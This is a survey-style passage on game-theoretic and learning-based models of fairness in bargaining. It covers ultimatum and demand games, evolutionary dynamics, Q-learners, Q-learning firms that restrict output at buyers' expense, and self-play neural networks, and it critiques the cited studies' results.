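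If the proposer offers 4, the responder can accept and earn 4 coins now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). It can also refuse and earn nothing now but 5 in every later round, which is worth 5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better when γ is above 0.5, and the responder gives up even less by refusing an offer below 4. The threat to refuse is then credible, so the proposer does best by offering 5.

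But the same reasoning applies if both players expect offers of 2, or of 9, and the required γ is still 0.5. Patient players can therefore sustain 8–2 or 1–9 as easily as 5–5. The general result, called the folk theorem, is that if players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them almost any pair of average payoffs, including wasteful ones, that leaves each player better off than the worst the other could impose on it. The argument does need an uncertain ending. If both players know which round is the last, the responder has no reason to refuse 1 coin in that round, so it has nothing to gain by refusing in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

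Bargaining over a single surplus can have many equilibria too. In *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model*, the two sides play another game with each other in every period without an agreement and receive its payoffs. If the players are patient, the negotiation can have several subgame-perfect equilibria, and in some of them the players delay agreement even though both are rational and know everything about the game.

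Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, get a similar result by allowing bargainers to leave. In their model of a hiring market, firms and candidates are identical apart from their strategies, and a coin toss decides who makes the first offer. After a refusal, either side may leave at a cost and look for another partner. If firms treat all candidates alike, the paper's formulas allow the firm any share from about 6% to about 94% when the game discount is 0.9 and the cost parameter is 0.1. Each of these divisions is subgame-perfect, so every threat behind it is credible. Which one occurs depends on a shared expectation about what each side could get elsewhere. Two groups of equally able candidates can also end up with very different wages in the same market.

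### Reputation in an evolving population

If almost any division can be an equilibrium, a theory of fairness has to explain which one a population reaches. Evolutionary models start with a mixture of strategies and let the more successful ones spread through inheritance or imitation. In the replicator equation, which describes this process, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

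*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) begins with a reduced game that has only two possible offers, low and high, both below half. Suppose these are 1 and 4 out of 10 coins. Each player acts once as proposer and once as responder. A selfish player offers 1 and accepts 1. A fair player offers 4 and refuses 1. A soft player offers 4 but would accept 1. The fourth combination, offering 1 and refusing 1, never does better than the selfish strategy and dies out. The table gives the row player's total payoff against each opponent.

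| | Selfish | Soft | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Soft | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Fair | 6 | 10 | 10 |

When all players are either selfish or fair, the outcome depends on the starting mixture, and fairness wins if selfish players make up less than 60%. Soft players undermine fairness because they earn as much as fair players when everyone makes high offers, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. Against a selfish player, soft players earn 7 and fair players earn 6, because fair players lose the offers they refuse. Once fair players fall below a third of those making high offers, selfish players earn more than the rest and take over.

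Soft players can no longer free-ride once responders have reputations. For example, if some proposers learn that a responder has accepted low offers in the past, players who usually offer 4 might offer soft and selfish responders only 3 on average.

| | Selfish | Soft | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Soft | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Fair | 7 | 11 | 10 |

Fair players now earn one coin more than soft players against both soft and fair opponents, so drift no longer erodes fairness. An entirely selfish population is still stable, but when only selfish and fair players are present, selfishness now takes over only if more than 70% of players start out selfish. Nowak and colleagues conclude that if random changes keep disturbing the population, fairness replaces selfishness in the long run. If proposers always know whom they face, and offer 1 whenever the responder will accept it, only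 the fair strategy remains strictly stable.

Results from two-offer games do not always hold in the full game, and *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues for relating the two explicitly. Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players who could choose any offer and any acceptance threshold. Players reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and their offspring's offers and thresholds differed from their own by at most 0.005. Proposers made the smaller of their usual offer and the lowest offer they knew the responder had accepted, and occasionally offered slightly less. Offers and thresholds fell close to zero when no information spread, but rose to nearly half as a larger fraction of players learned of each accepted deal.

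Offers in the model stopped at an even split partly because the simulation excluded any strategy whose offer and threshold added up to more than the surplus. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge in a note that, without this limit, a high level of information drives offers towards 100%, because a responder whose threshold everyone knows is in effect making the ultimatum. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2022), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game: Why do people reject unfair offers?*, rebuilt the model without the restriction and found the same result when proposers always knew the threshold. Reputation therefore explains why responders gain power, but it does not by itself explain why the split should be even.

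### Noisy learning as a rival account

In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) explain why responders refuse low offers without appealing to reputation. They divide a surplus of 40 units between a population of proposers and a population of responders that both follow the replicator equation. If every offer and every minimum acceptable offer is equally common at first, the proposers settle on offering 9 units, or 22.5%. Low offers become rare before all the responders have learned to accept them, which can also happen in self-play.

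To test whether a steady supply of low offers would teach responders to accept them, Gale and colleagues had a small fraction of each population pick strategies at random. The result depended on which side had more of this noise. With equal noise, the usual offer was 7 units. It was 9 when responders were at least ten times as noisy as proposers, and 1, the selfish result, when proposers were a hundred times as noisy as responders. They argue that responders should be the noisier side, because a responder facing a tiny offer loses little by making a mistake. When they made noise depend on what was at stake, the offer was 9 in all 16 settings they tried.

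Their calculations also show that an early plateau can be misleading. With proposer noise of 1% and responder noise of 0.01%, the population soon levelled off at an offer of 9, with its composition steady to five decimal places, but it later moved to an offer of 1. Someone who stopped the process at the plateau would have concluded that proposers were moderately generous.

This account does not produce even splits. The usual offer hardly changed even when up to 95% of the random choices were exactly half, because a responder who insists on half earns too little when proposers offer less. Gale and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the 20% figure, which changes with the kind of noise.

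A more serious objection, from Akdeniz and van Veelen, is that random choices spread evenly over all offers average half the surplus, so they tend to raise offers in a selfish population. When they replaced these choices with small random steps from a player's current strategy, it took much more noise to reach the same offers and thresholds. Both versions also predict that the most common threshold is zero and that higher ones are progressively rarer, but in the experiments they pooled, more people had thresholds between 25% and 50% than below 25%. They conclude that a model can explain human refusals only if people benefit from being known to refuse, as they do in the reputation model. Many machine learning agents also explore by occasionally choosing an action uniformly at random, so some of their generosity could come from that setting.

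### Copying the partner's last move

Two agents that meet repeatedly can respond to each other directly, without relying on reputation to spread information between strangers. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) studies this case with separate populations of proposers and responders. In each round, the proposer offers half or a low share, and the responder simultaneously demands half or the low share. Either side can use a form of tit-for-tat, which starts with half and then copies the other side's last move.

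Two copiers split the surplus evenly in every round. To see whether a selfish proposer could exploit a copying responder, let the low share be 5%. In round one the responder demands half, so the selfish proposer gets nothing. In round two the responder copies the low offer and demands only 5%, and the proposer keeps 95% from then on. If γ is the chance of another round, the selfish proposer averages 0.95γ per round, and a proposer that offers half averages 0.5. Exploitation therefore pays when γ exceeds

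0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.526,

which corresponds to an expected length of about 2.1 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, longer games favour tit-for-tat, because copying a defection punishes it. In this game, a responder that copies a low offer is giving in to it.

A tough responder always demands half, so a selfish proposer earns nothing from it in any round. Together with copying proposers, tough responders can keep out a small group of selfish proposers and undemanding responders however long the game lasts, but not selfish proposers who arrive with copying responders. Copying responders earn as much as tough ones while all offers are high, much as soft players did in the earlier model.

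Mandal and colleagues also simulated finite populations over 100,000 generations, starting from universal selfishness. With 50 players on each side, fair play was more common at γ = 0.3 than at γ = 0.9, where pairs of copiers almost disappeared. This differs from the folk theorem, in which patience makes fairness easier to sustain, because the responders react differently to a low offer. The responder in the earlier example keeps refusing until the offers improve, while a copier refuses once and then concedes. In the model, responders also choose a demand before seeing the offer, unlike in the ordinary ultimatum game, and players never make mistakes.

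### Where learning algorithms settle

Kamp and Fish prove convergence results for two individual learners, a setting closer to self-play than a model of evolving populations is. Their learners use the Follow the Regularized Leader algorithm. At each step, it picks the strategy that maximizes what the learner would have earned against all the opponent's past play, minus a penalty for departing from a fixed reference point. In the convergence theorems, this penalty is smaller than the gap between adjacent possible offers, so it only breaks ties.

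For the ultimatum game, they prove that the two learners settle on

min(first offer, responder's first threshold, responder's reference point),

provided that none of these is zero or the whole surplus. Suppose there are 10 coins, the first offer is 4, the first threshold is 3 and the responder's reference point is 6. The responder accepts. In hindsight, an offer of 3 would have been enough, so the proposer offers 3 next. Meanwhile, the responder has raised its threshold to 4, the highest that would have cost it nothing, and it refuses. That refusal costs it 3 coins, so it goes back to a threshold of 3 and stays there. The proposer returns to offering 4 for a while, but the evidence that 3 is enough builds up, and by about the ninth round it offers 3 permanently.

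The starting values therefore determine the final division. If each of the three numbers is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9, only 61 of the 729 combinations end in an even split, and 604 leave the responder with less than half. A responder that starts by demanding half still ends up with 1 coin if the first offer is 1. An even split in this setting is evidence of how the researchers initialised the learners, not of a tendency towards fairness.

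Outcomes in the two-round game depend even more on the learners' starting plans. Kamp and Fish give an example with δ = 0.9 in which a firm always opens by offering half, and shares are measured in sixteenths. A candidate who initially plans to accept 1/16, and to offer the firm everything in round two, ends up with 1/16. A candidate who starts by demanding 15/16, and plans a small counter-offer, ends up with 15/16. Backward induction gives the candidate 90% in both cases. The learners reach a Nash equilibrium each time, but it can be far from the subgame-perfect one. In Kamp and Fish's simulations of this game, every starting point they tried led to an equilibrium within 300 steps, and most of these equilibria were unequal.

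### What the proofs leave open about trained networks

Kamp and Fish's learners receive far more information than most trained agents because they find out after every round what each alternative strategy would have earned. Networks trained by reinforcement learning and simple table-based learners see only the reward for the move they made, and the convergence theorems cover neither. Kamp and Fish also prove that a version of their algorithm performs nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy, but that version uses a different penalty from the one in the convergence theorems.

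The proofs also treat each strategy as separate, with its own record. In a neural network, the same weights determine the response to every offer, so an update after an offer of 4 can change the response to an offer of 1. The network may start accepting low offers it has never received, or it may keep refusing low offers even though refusing has never earned it a reward. Neither the replicator equation nor the convergence theorems describe this kind of generalisation.

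Evolutionary models differ in whom players learn from. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts imitation, in which players copy others who earn more, with reinforcement learning, in which they learn from their own results. Gale and colleagues show that some simple learning rules also lead to the replicator equation, so the two approaches can agree. But two networks in self-play have no successful neighbours to copy, and they have no reputation unless the researchers provide a record of past deals.

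The equilibrium shares are still useful for designing experiments. At δ = 0.9, adding a seventh round to a six-round game should raise a selfish first proposer's share from 24.7% to 77.8%. If a trained pair divides the surplus evenly in both games, it has not learned the subgame-perfect solution. The pair might have a fair disposition, or it might have settled on a Nash equilibrium that depends on the responder's threat to refuse low offers, even though the responder no longer practises refusing them. To test whether the responder would still carry out the threat, an experimenter can offer it a range of low shares in the last round, when refusing can no longer bring a better offer.

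## Simulations with simple table-based learners

Kamp and Fish's convergence proofs do not cover Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, so researchers study it by simulation. A Q-learner stores everything it has learned in a small table, which lets researchers trace how two self-interested learners arrive at an even or uneven division.

### Learning from a table

A Q-table has a row for each situation and a column for each possible move. Each entry estimates the total reward, now and later, from making that move in that situation. After every round, the learner updates the entry for the move it made:

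new entry = (1 − λ) × old entry + λ × (reward + γ × highest entry in the row for the next situation).

Here λ is the learning rate, which sets how much weight the latest round gets relative to past experience, and γ is the learning discount. Suppose λ is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and a responder accepts 30% of a surplus of 1 in every round. Its table entry for accepting that share settles at 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, because the update leaves that value unchanged: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 3) = 3.

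Zheng and colleagues applied this method to their ultimatum game with three offers and three acceptance thresholds. Two players alternate as proposer and responder, and each has a separate table for each role. Every table has nine rows, one for each combination of offer and threshold in the previous round. A proposer can therefore learn, for example, to offer half after the responder has refused 30%.

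The entries start at random values between 0 and 1. In each round, a player has a 1% chance of making a random move and otherwise picks the move with the highest entry in the current row. Zheng and colleagues started measuring only after each of the 100 pairs had played 100 million rounds.

### When the learners settle on half

In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) used offers and thresholds of 30%, 50% and 80%. The fair option, 50%, dominates when learning is slow (λ = 0.1) and the learners give future rewards a lot of weight (γ = 0.9). Fair offers and fair thresholds then each have a frequency of about 85%, and low offers and low thresholds make up nearly all the rest. If γ is only 0.1, the low offer and the low threshold dominate instead.

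Patience matters because a responder has to give up income now to get better offers later. The calculation is simplest when roles are fixed, and Zheng and colleagues found much the same pattern in that version. At γ = 0.9, accepting 30% forever is worth 3, and getting half forever is worth 5. If one refusal persuades the proposer to switch to half, refusing is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If it takes four refusals, refusing is worth 3.28, which is still better than accepting, but if it takes five, it is worth only 2.95. At γ = 0.1, the responder is worse off refusing even if the proposer switches after one refusal.

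The higher the low offer, the less a responder has to gain from holding out. The table shows how often fair offers occurred in the simulations and how many rounds a responder can lose and still gain from holding out, both at γ = 0.9.

| Low offer | Rounds a responder can afford to lose | Frequency of fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | Close to 100% |
| 25% | 6 | About 80% |
| 45% | 1, which only breaks even | About 50% |

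The size of the high option hardly matters, because almost no player chooses it.

Zheng and colleagues see a parallel with human behaviour, since their responders would refuse offers below 20% about 80% of the time. This figure is based on how often responders set their threshold at half, whereas the human refusal rates come from offers that people actually turned down. The simulated responders rarely receive low offers by that point, because most proposers are also offering half.

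Fast learning undermines the even split in a different way. A proposer whose offers of 30% are always accepted has an entry of 7 for making them, while offering half is worth 5. After one refusal, the entry for the low offer becomes

(1 − λ) × 7 + λ × 0.9 × 5 = 7 − 2.5λ,

which is below 5 only if λ is above 0.8. With λ = 0.9, a single stray refusal is therefore enough to make the proposer offer half, even if the responder has already gone back to accepting 30%. In simulations with both λ and γ at 0.9, and with 10% random moves, about 47% of rounds with an accepted low offer led straight to one in which the proposer offered half to a responder who would have taken less. Some of the fair offers in fast-learning pairs are thus overreactions to recent bad luck.

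### How the conventions form

At the start, all the moves are about equally common, so offering half earns the proposer the most on average. An offer of 30% meets only one of the three thresholds and earns an average of 0.7 / 3, or about 0.23. An offer of half meets two and earns about 0.33. An offer of 80% meets all three but earns only 0.2. Responders with the 80% threshold do worst because they reject two offers in three.

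The learners first abandon moves that lead to failed deals or poor payoffs. Zheng and colleagues observed that responders' use of the 80% threshold declined first, and proposers then made fewer offers of 80%. By about round 60,000, nearly every deal succeeded. Some pairs offered and demanded half, others offered and accepted 30%, and in a third group the proposer offered half although the responder would have accepted 30%.

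The even split does not last for pairs in this last group. The responder gets the same payoff whether its threshold is 30% or 50%, so it has no reason to raise it. The proposer eventually tries offering 30%, finds that the responder accepts, and keeps the extra 20%.

Once the pair has moved to low offers, the responder may try demanding half. If the proposer gives in, both earn steady rewards and keep splitting evenly. If the proposer holds out, the responder loses income and goes back to accepting 30%. A pair that splits evenly can also move to low offers early on, when the responder lowers its threshold at random. The responder loses nothing until the proposer learns that it will accept less. The soft players in Nowak and colleagues' model undermined fairness in the same way.

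Zheng and colleagues describe the outcome as a branching process: once the table entries have settled, random moves rarely shift a pair from its convention. A frequency of 80% would then mainly reflect differences between pairs rather than variation within each pair. Anyone who trains a single pair can therefore get either convention from the same program with the same settings.

### Whether self-interest is enough

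Zheng and colleagues conclude from these results that people's motivation to maximise their own long-term reward is enough to explain fairness without outside factors. Their learners have no neighbours to imitate, no reputation among strangers and no dislike of inequality. The result also holds when roles are random, and for 50 players in a ring, who chose fair moves more than 80% of the time. But each player in the ring keeps separate tables for its two neighbours, so the ring still consists of repeated games between pairs.

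Unlike in a single ultimatum game, the players here meet the same partner repeatedly and can respond to the previous round. These conditions make a selfish player's threat to refuse an offer credible. The simulations show that simple learners can discover such a threat by trial and error, which the folk theorem does not guarantee. They do not explain why people refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again.

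Zhang and colleagues directly test how much the memory matters. In one version of their model, the proposer's table has only three rows, one for each offer it could have made in the previous round. The proposer still loses income when the responder refuses, but it cannot learn to respond differently to a refused low offer than to an accepted one. When neither player has a fairness motive, the even split disappears and both players settle on 30%.

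This is likely because the responder's refusals no longer move the proposer to a row of its table where offering half has the highest entry. The proposer would have to learn from a longer run of losses, and the responder would lose too much reward by refusing for that long. Learners with the same reward can therefore be fair or greedy depending on what the researchers let them observe.

The nine-row table also shows proposers the responder's threshold, even after a deal. A proposer that offers half can see that 30% would have been enough, whereas in an ordinary ultimatum game it would see only that the responder accepted. Knowledge of thresholds also gave responders their power in Nowak and colleagues' reputation model. A proposer that remembered only its own offer and whether the responder accepted it would be a more realistic middle case.

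Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the menu of offers is another limitation. It has only three options, and the even split is the middle one. If the middle option instead offered the responder 60%, it would still beat the low offer at the start, earning the proposer 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27, compared with 0.23. A patient responder would gain even more by insisting on it. This suggests the learners might settle on 60% just as readily, in which case the original result would have little to do with equality. Rerunning the simulation with a 60% middle option would test this.

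When the low offer is 45%, the learners are about as likely to settle on it as on 50%, which also suggests that they have no special preference for an even split. In a 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues describe a design without a fixed menu, in which players on a grid raise, lower or keep their current offers and thresholds. Patience and slow learning generally increased fairness there too. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that other models of learning may reproduce the same behaviour, so matching human results does not show that people learn this way.

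### Adding fairness to the reward

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment gives the learners a fairness motive. Each player has a second table, which it updates with a reward r whenever both players receive the same payoff. To choose a move, it combines the two entries:

(1 − ω) × payoff entry + ω × fairness entry,

where ω is the weight on fairness. Roles are fixed, and the other settings match those of the earlier experiment. As ω rises, the frequency of fair offers goes from about 85% to nearly 100%.

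The responders' thresholds change less predictably. With r = 0.2, most responders demand half when ω is 0.2, most would accept 30% when ω is 0.5, and most again demand half when ω is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues call the responders at middle values of ω "forgiving", because they accept an occasional low offer from a proposer that is normally fair.

This reversal occurs because responders in the middle range don't need a high threshold once proposers offer half without the threat of refusal. The threshold then matters only when a proposer makes a low offer at random. Accepting 30% is worth 0.3 × (1 − ω) to the responder, while refusing is worth 0.2 × ω because it leaves both players with nothing, which counts as equal. If the decision has no effect on later offers, accepting is better when ω is below 0.6.

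When ω approaches 1, the responders choose all three thresholds about equally often, including 80%. Demanding 80% from a proposer that offers half makes the deal fail but still earns the full fairness reward. About a third of deals between two players that care only about fairness would therefore fail. The reward has the same flaw as a payoff gap used as a measure, since both treat shared failure as a perfect result.

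In the version where the proposer remembers only its own last offer, Zhang and colleagues also tested a case in which only the responder had a fairness motive. With enough weight on fairness, the responder consistently refused low offers, and the purely selfish proposer learned to offer half. An even split therefore does not require both players to be fair-minded. To tell this proposer apart from one with its own fairness motive, researchers would have to test it against a responder that accepts any offer.

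Much earlier, in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) built fairness into their learners rather than asking whether it would emerge from self-interest. Their agents maximise Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequality aversion, in which α measures the dislike of having less than others and β the dislike of having more. Each learner stores an average demand and a range around it instead of a table. It compares the payoff from the average with that from a random demand nearby, and moves towards the better one.

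In the two-player ultimatum game, only the proposer learns. The responder follows a fixed rule, refusing any offer whose value under the formula is below zero. The results over 1,000 runs closely match the chosen numbers.

| Dislike of being ahead (β) | Can the responder refuse? | Proposer's share | Responder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | No | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | Yes, with α = 0.6 | 72% | 28% |

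In the last case, the formula predicts a threshold of 0.6 / 2.2, or 27.3%. The experiment shows that a simple learner can find the best offer for a given set of preferences, but it provides no evidence about where those preferences come from. The runs began at an equal split, but de Jong and colleagues report that other workable starting points led to the same results.

De Jong and colleagues also had both players learn in the demand game, where the basic learning rule failed in every run. A player that demands even slightly more than the other has left earns nothing, and a learner that earns nothing from both of the demands it compares can't tell whether to raise or lower its demand. The researchers added a rule that lowers the demand whenever this happens, so the agents' tendency to back down after a failure was partly programmed. They also limited the size of each adjustment. With these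 changes, every run kept to a workable division, and the players averaged 48.2% each.

### Learners that invent their own demands

The experiments so far give learners a short list of options or start them near an agreement. Freeborn (2023), in *Efficiency and fairness trade-offs in two player bargaining games*, does neither. Two players repeatedly play the demand game. Each starts with no demands to choose from, so must first invent one by drawing a random number between 0 and 1.

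Every demand starts with a weight of 1, and a player chooses each demand with probability proportional to its weight. When both players get what they asked for, each adds its reward to the weight of the demand it used. For example, if one player demands 0.2 with a weight of 1 and the other demands 0.4 with a weight of 2, the weights rise to 1.2 and 2.4. If the demands add up to more than 1, the weights stay the same. The option to invent a new demand keeps a weight of 1, so players use it less often as the other weights grow.

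Early luck can trap both players in poor habits. Suppose one player has repeatedly succeeded in demanding 0.6. The other then usually gets nothing when it asks for more than 0.4, so it builds up weight on a lower demand, such as 0.35. Neither would gain by lowering its demand, and 5% of the resource goes unclaimed. After 10,000 rounds, the second player's weights could add up to about 3,500, so it would have roughly a 1 in 3,500 chance per round of trying something new. Even then, only a demand between 0.35 and 0.4 would improve on its present one.

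Freeborn ran 10,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds each. Average efficiency, the share of the resource that the players received, was 0.78, and the average fairness score was 0.81. Higher reported scores mean fairer outcomes, although the printed formula for fairness is a payoff gap, which would make lower scores fairer. The reported scores appear to be one minus the gap between the players' average payoffs. If so, the better-off player gets about 48.5% of the resource, the other gets 29.5%, and 22% is wasted.

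These learners end up much further from an even split than the patient Q-learners, which several differences could explain. They do not remember the previous round or take future rewards into account, so a player cannot learn to refuse now to get more later. They also choose from a continuous range of demands and play far fewer rounds. The comparison is therefore only suggestive, but it gives another reason to doubt that slow trial and error alone leads to equality.

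Forgetting can stop players from repeating old demands, and in one of Freeborn's variants it rules out the most lopsided divisions. In this variant, a player occasionally picks one of its demands, favoring those with more weight, and subtracts 1 from that demand's weight. At a forgetting rate of 0.3 per round, a demand that the player always uses loses an average of 0.3 in weight each round, so a demand below 0.3 loses weight faster than it can gain it. Demands above 0.7 cannot last either, because they leave the partner with less than 0.3.

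In another variant, the player picks which demand to weaken with equal probability, whatever its weight. The table shows selected results for both.

| Forgetting rate | Heavier demands more likely: efficiency / fairness | All demands equally likely: efficiency / fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 0.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.83 |
| 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.99 | 0.86 / 0.97 |
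| 0.50 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.99 |

When all demands are equally likely to weaken, a little forgetting reduces waste but makes the divisions less equal. Freeborn attributes this to luck, since one player may lose its high demands before they have built up any weight, leaving the other free to establish its own. At higher rates of forgetting, both players are more likely to lose their high demands this way.

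Players that learn almost nothing get the highest fairness scores. Two players that choose every demand at random together ask for more than the whole resource half the time and otherwise claim an average of two thirds of it, so their efficiency is one third. Their fairness score is 1.00 because neither has a lasting advantage. A high fairness score is therefore informative only when efficiency is also high, as it is at a forgetting rate of 0.46 in the second variant. A small increase in that rate, to 0.52, lowers efficiency from 0.86 to 0.50.

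Players did better when they experimented a lot at first and less over time than when they experimented at a constant rate. When Freeborn fixed the chance of inventing a demand instead of letting it decline, efficiency never exceeded 0.76, and fairness at that level was about 0.71.

### Firms in unequal positions

In all of these games, the two sides have the same no-deal outcome. Martin and colleagues studied Q-learners whose positions differ, using their market of two firms that can earn more by jointly restricting output. In the first version, both firms have a unit cost of 19. Over six further versions, one firm's cost falls by 3 each time and the other's rises by 3, until they reach 1 and 37. Total output under ordinary competition is 48 units in all seven versions.

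In each period, each firm chooses one of 16 output levels, from 0 to 45 units. Its table has a row for each of the 256 possible combinations of the firms' outputs in the previous period. Firms choose at random less often over time, and a run ends when the best choice in every row has stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Martin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each cost level.

The firms never exchange messages, but they still have to settle how much to produce in total and how much each gives up. They settled on a total output of about 40 units. In more than 60% of the runs at every cost level, neither firm could have gained by departing once from what it had learned. When Martin and colleagues removed the firms' memory of the previous period, profits fell to roughly the competitive level. As in the ultimatum game, learners with the same reward reached a different bargain once they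 could no longer respond to each other's last move.

Martin and colleagues then compared the profits with several bargaining criteria. The next table gives each criterion's typical error in predicting the firms' joint profit (the square root of the average squared error across the seven cost levels). The last column covers a second set of simulations, in which one firm's cost stays at 19 and only the other's rises.

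| Criterion | Assumed no-deal outcome | Error, main costs | Error, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal relative gains | Rival floods the market | 26 | 40 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Ordinary competition | 29 | 18 |
| Equal relative gains | Ordinary competition | 67 | 29 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Rival floods the market | 201 | 48 |
| Equal split | None needed | 382 | 94 |

Joint profits ranged from about 1,275 to 1,800 in the main simulations, so an error of 26 is small. Equal relative gains fits these simulations best, but Kalai–Smorodinsky fits almost as well and does better with the other costs. The choice of no-deal outcome makes as much difference as the choice of criterion. Only the equal split clearly fits poorly in both sets.

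The errors in the table concern the size of the joint profit, not how the firms divide it. The evidence on the division is a plot of each firm's profits, which lie close to equal relative gains at every cost level in the main simulations. The algorithm does not calculate relative gains. One possible explanation is that a firm that earns more in a flooded market can better withstand retaliation, so it can hold out for more.

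The fit also needs careful interpretation in the most unequal market, where the best-fitting version of equal relative gains assigns about 1,751 to the efficient firm and 70 to the other. The efficient firm would lose slightly from this bargain, since it earns 1,764 by competing. The simulated joint profit was about 1,800, the same as under competition, so the firms cannot both have gained much.

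When the firms have equal costs, the bargain is even and both firms gain, but their customers lose. The price in this market is 91 minus total output. Under competition, the firms sell 48 units at a price of 43 and earn 576 each. If they cut output to 40 units, the price rises to 51 and each earns 640, which is close to the simulated result. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, is half the square of total output here, so it falls from 1,152 to 800.

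The two firms together therefore gain 128, while buyers lose 352. This outcome would count as perfectly even under any fairness measure based only on the firms' payoffs, because the buyers are not players in the game. Output rose somewhat as the firms' costs diverged, but it stayed below the competitive level in all seven versions, so buyers lost whether or not the firms shared the profits equally.

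## Neural networks trained to bargain against themselves

Q-tables are impractical when an offer can be any fraction of several goods, so researchers use neural networks for such games. However, they cannot read a network's expected rewards directly, as they can a table's. When two networks settle on an even division, researchers have to infer why from how the rewards changed during training and how the networks respond to other offers.

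### Chang's two networks

Chang's 2020 thesis examined whether networks trained only on their own payoff would learn to exploit weak opponents, adapt to different ones and cooperate. Each bargainer uses two networks. The first decides whether to accept an offer. It takes in the offer and the round number and produces scores for accepting and refusing, which determine the probability of each. If it refuses, the second network takes in the same information and makes a counter-offer. When there are three items, the second network produces a centre and a spread for each item and draws the share to propose at random from a distribution with those values, so a wider spread leads to more varied offers.

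Both networks also predict their own reward, and each update compares the actual reward with this prediction instead of with an average of past rewards. Neither network receives the two sides' values or any record of earlier negotiations, so it can store what it learns about its partner only in its weights.

The bargainers have 20 rounds. A deal earns each side the value of its share, and failure to agree earns both sides −1 instead of the usual 0. This penalty stays the same while the surplus shrinks, so it matters most near the deadline. Suppose a proposer can offer either half or a tenth of a surplus that starts at 1 and loses 10% each round. In round 20 the surplus is 0.135, so the proposer earns 0.068 if the other side accepts half and 0.122 if it accepts a tenth. If failure earned 0, offering half would earn more on average only if the other side refused low offers more than 44% of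 the time. With a penalty of −1, a refusal rate of about 5% is enough, so even slightly unpredictable refusals can make the low offer worse for the proposer.

### A choice between half and a tenth

Chang's simplest self-play experiment uses one good and two possible offers, half or a tenth. In one version the surplus shrinks to 0.9 times its size each round, and in the other it grows to 1.3 times its size.

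In the shrinking game, the second player's reward started low and rose during training, while the first player's fell, and negotiations became very short. Chang infers that the second player learned to refuse the opening offer and the first learned to accept the counter-offer. According to Chang, perfectly rational players would have settled immediately, so the refusal needs a special explanation.

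Backward induction suggests otherwise if the second player makes the last offer. In round 20 the second player can keep 90%, because the first player prefers 10% to a payoff of −1. In round 19 the second player refuses even an equal split, because 90% of the next round's surplus is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the current one. In round 18 the first player accepts 10%, because holding out until round 20 would bring it only 8.1%. The pattern repeats back to the start, so the second player rejects the opening offer and offers 10% in round two, which the first player accepts. The payoffs are 0.09 for the first player and 0.81 for the second. Two selfish players would behave much as Chang's networks did.

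If the first player makes the last offer instead, it offers a tenth in round one and the second player accepts. The thesis is unclear about who makes the last offer. Its reward formula requires a deal before round 20, which would give the first player the last offer. But the largest surplus it reports for the growing game, 1.3^19 = 146, is the surplus in round 20.

In the growing game, the networks learned to wait until close to the deadline. Selfish players would wait too, because whichever player has the last offer can refuse everything until then and claim 90% of the final surplus. Chang treats the waiting as cooperation, by analogy with the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop and the surplus grows until one does. Whoever stops takes the larger part, so backward induction predicts that the first player stops at once. That prediction doesn't carry over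 to the growing game, where a player needs the other's consent to take 90%.

More surprisingly, by the last round the first player offered half the surplus 53% of the time and a tenth 47% of the time. With a surplus of 146, offering half gives each side 73, while offering a tenth gives the proposer about 132 and the responder about 15. A selfish responder would accept 15 rather than reject the offer and get −1, so a selfish proposer would always offer a tenth.

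The proposer might have been responding to refusals, since offering half earns more reward than a low offer if the responder refuses low offers more than about 44% of the time. But a network with no preference between the two offers would also produce something close to a 53–47 mix. Chang also describes periods in training when the proposer switched to fair offers and its reward dipped, so the mix may not have been stable.

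### The collapse in the three-item game

Chang then let the networks divide the three items that the two sides value in opposite order. At the Nash point, each side gets 4 of its 6 possible points. The game discount was 0.95. At first the offering side earned more, because the accepting side took any offer that gave it something. Around epoch 1,600 of 3,000, both rewards fell to −1, after which the offering side began to concede more.

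Chang interprets the refusals as a non-credible threat that won the accepting side better offers. Chang considers this the most interesting result of the thesis and compares it with the role of reputation in Nowak and colleagues' evolutionary model.

Random exploration alone is unlikely to explain the collapse. Random refusals would end half of all negotiations without a deal only if the accepting side refused each of 20 offers with a probability of about 97%. That side must have learned to refuse almost every offer, at least for a while.

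The accepting network may have learned to wait. The same sudden drop occurred when Chang trained it against scripted opponents that concede over time. Waiting brought better offers until the network waited too long and missed the deadline. If the same thing happened in self-play, the network began refusing offers because doing so led to a better deal within the same negotiation, and the failures were a side effect.

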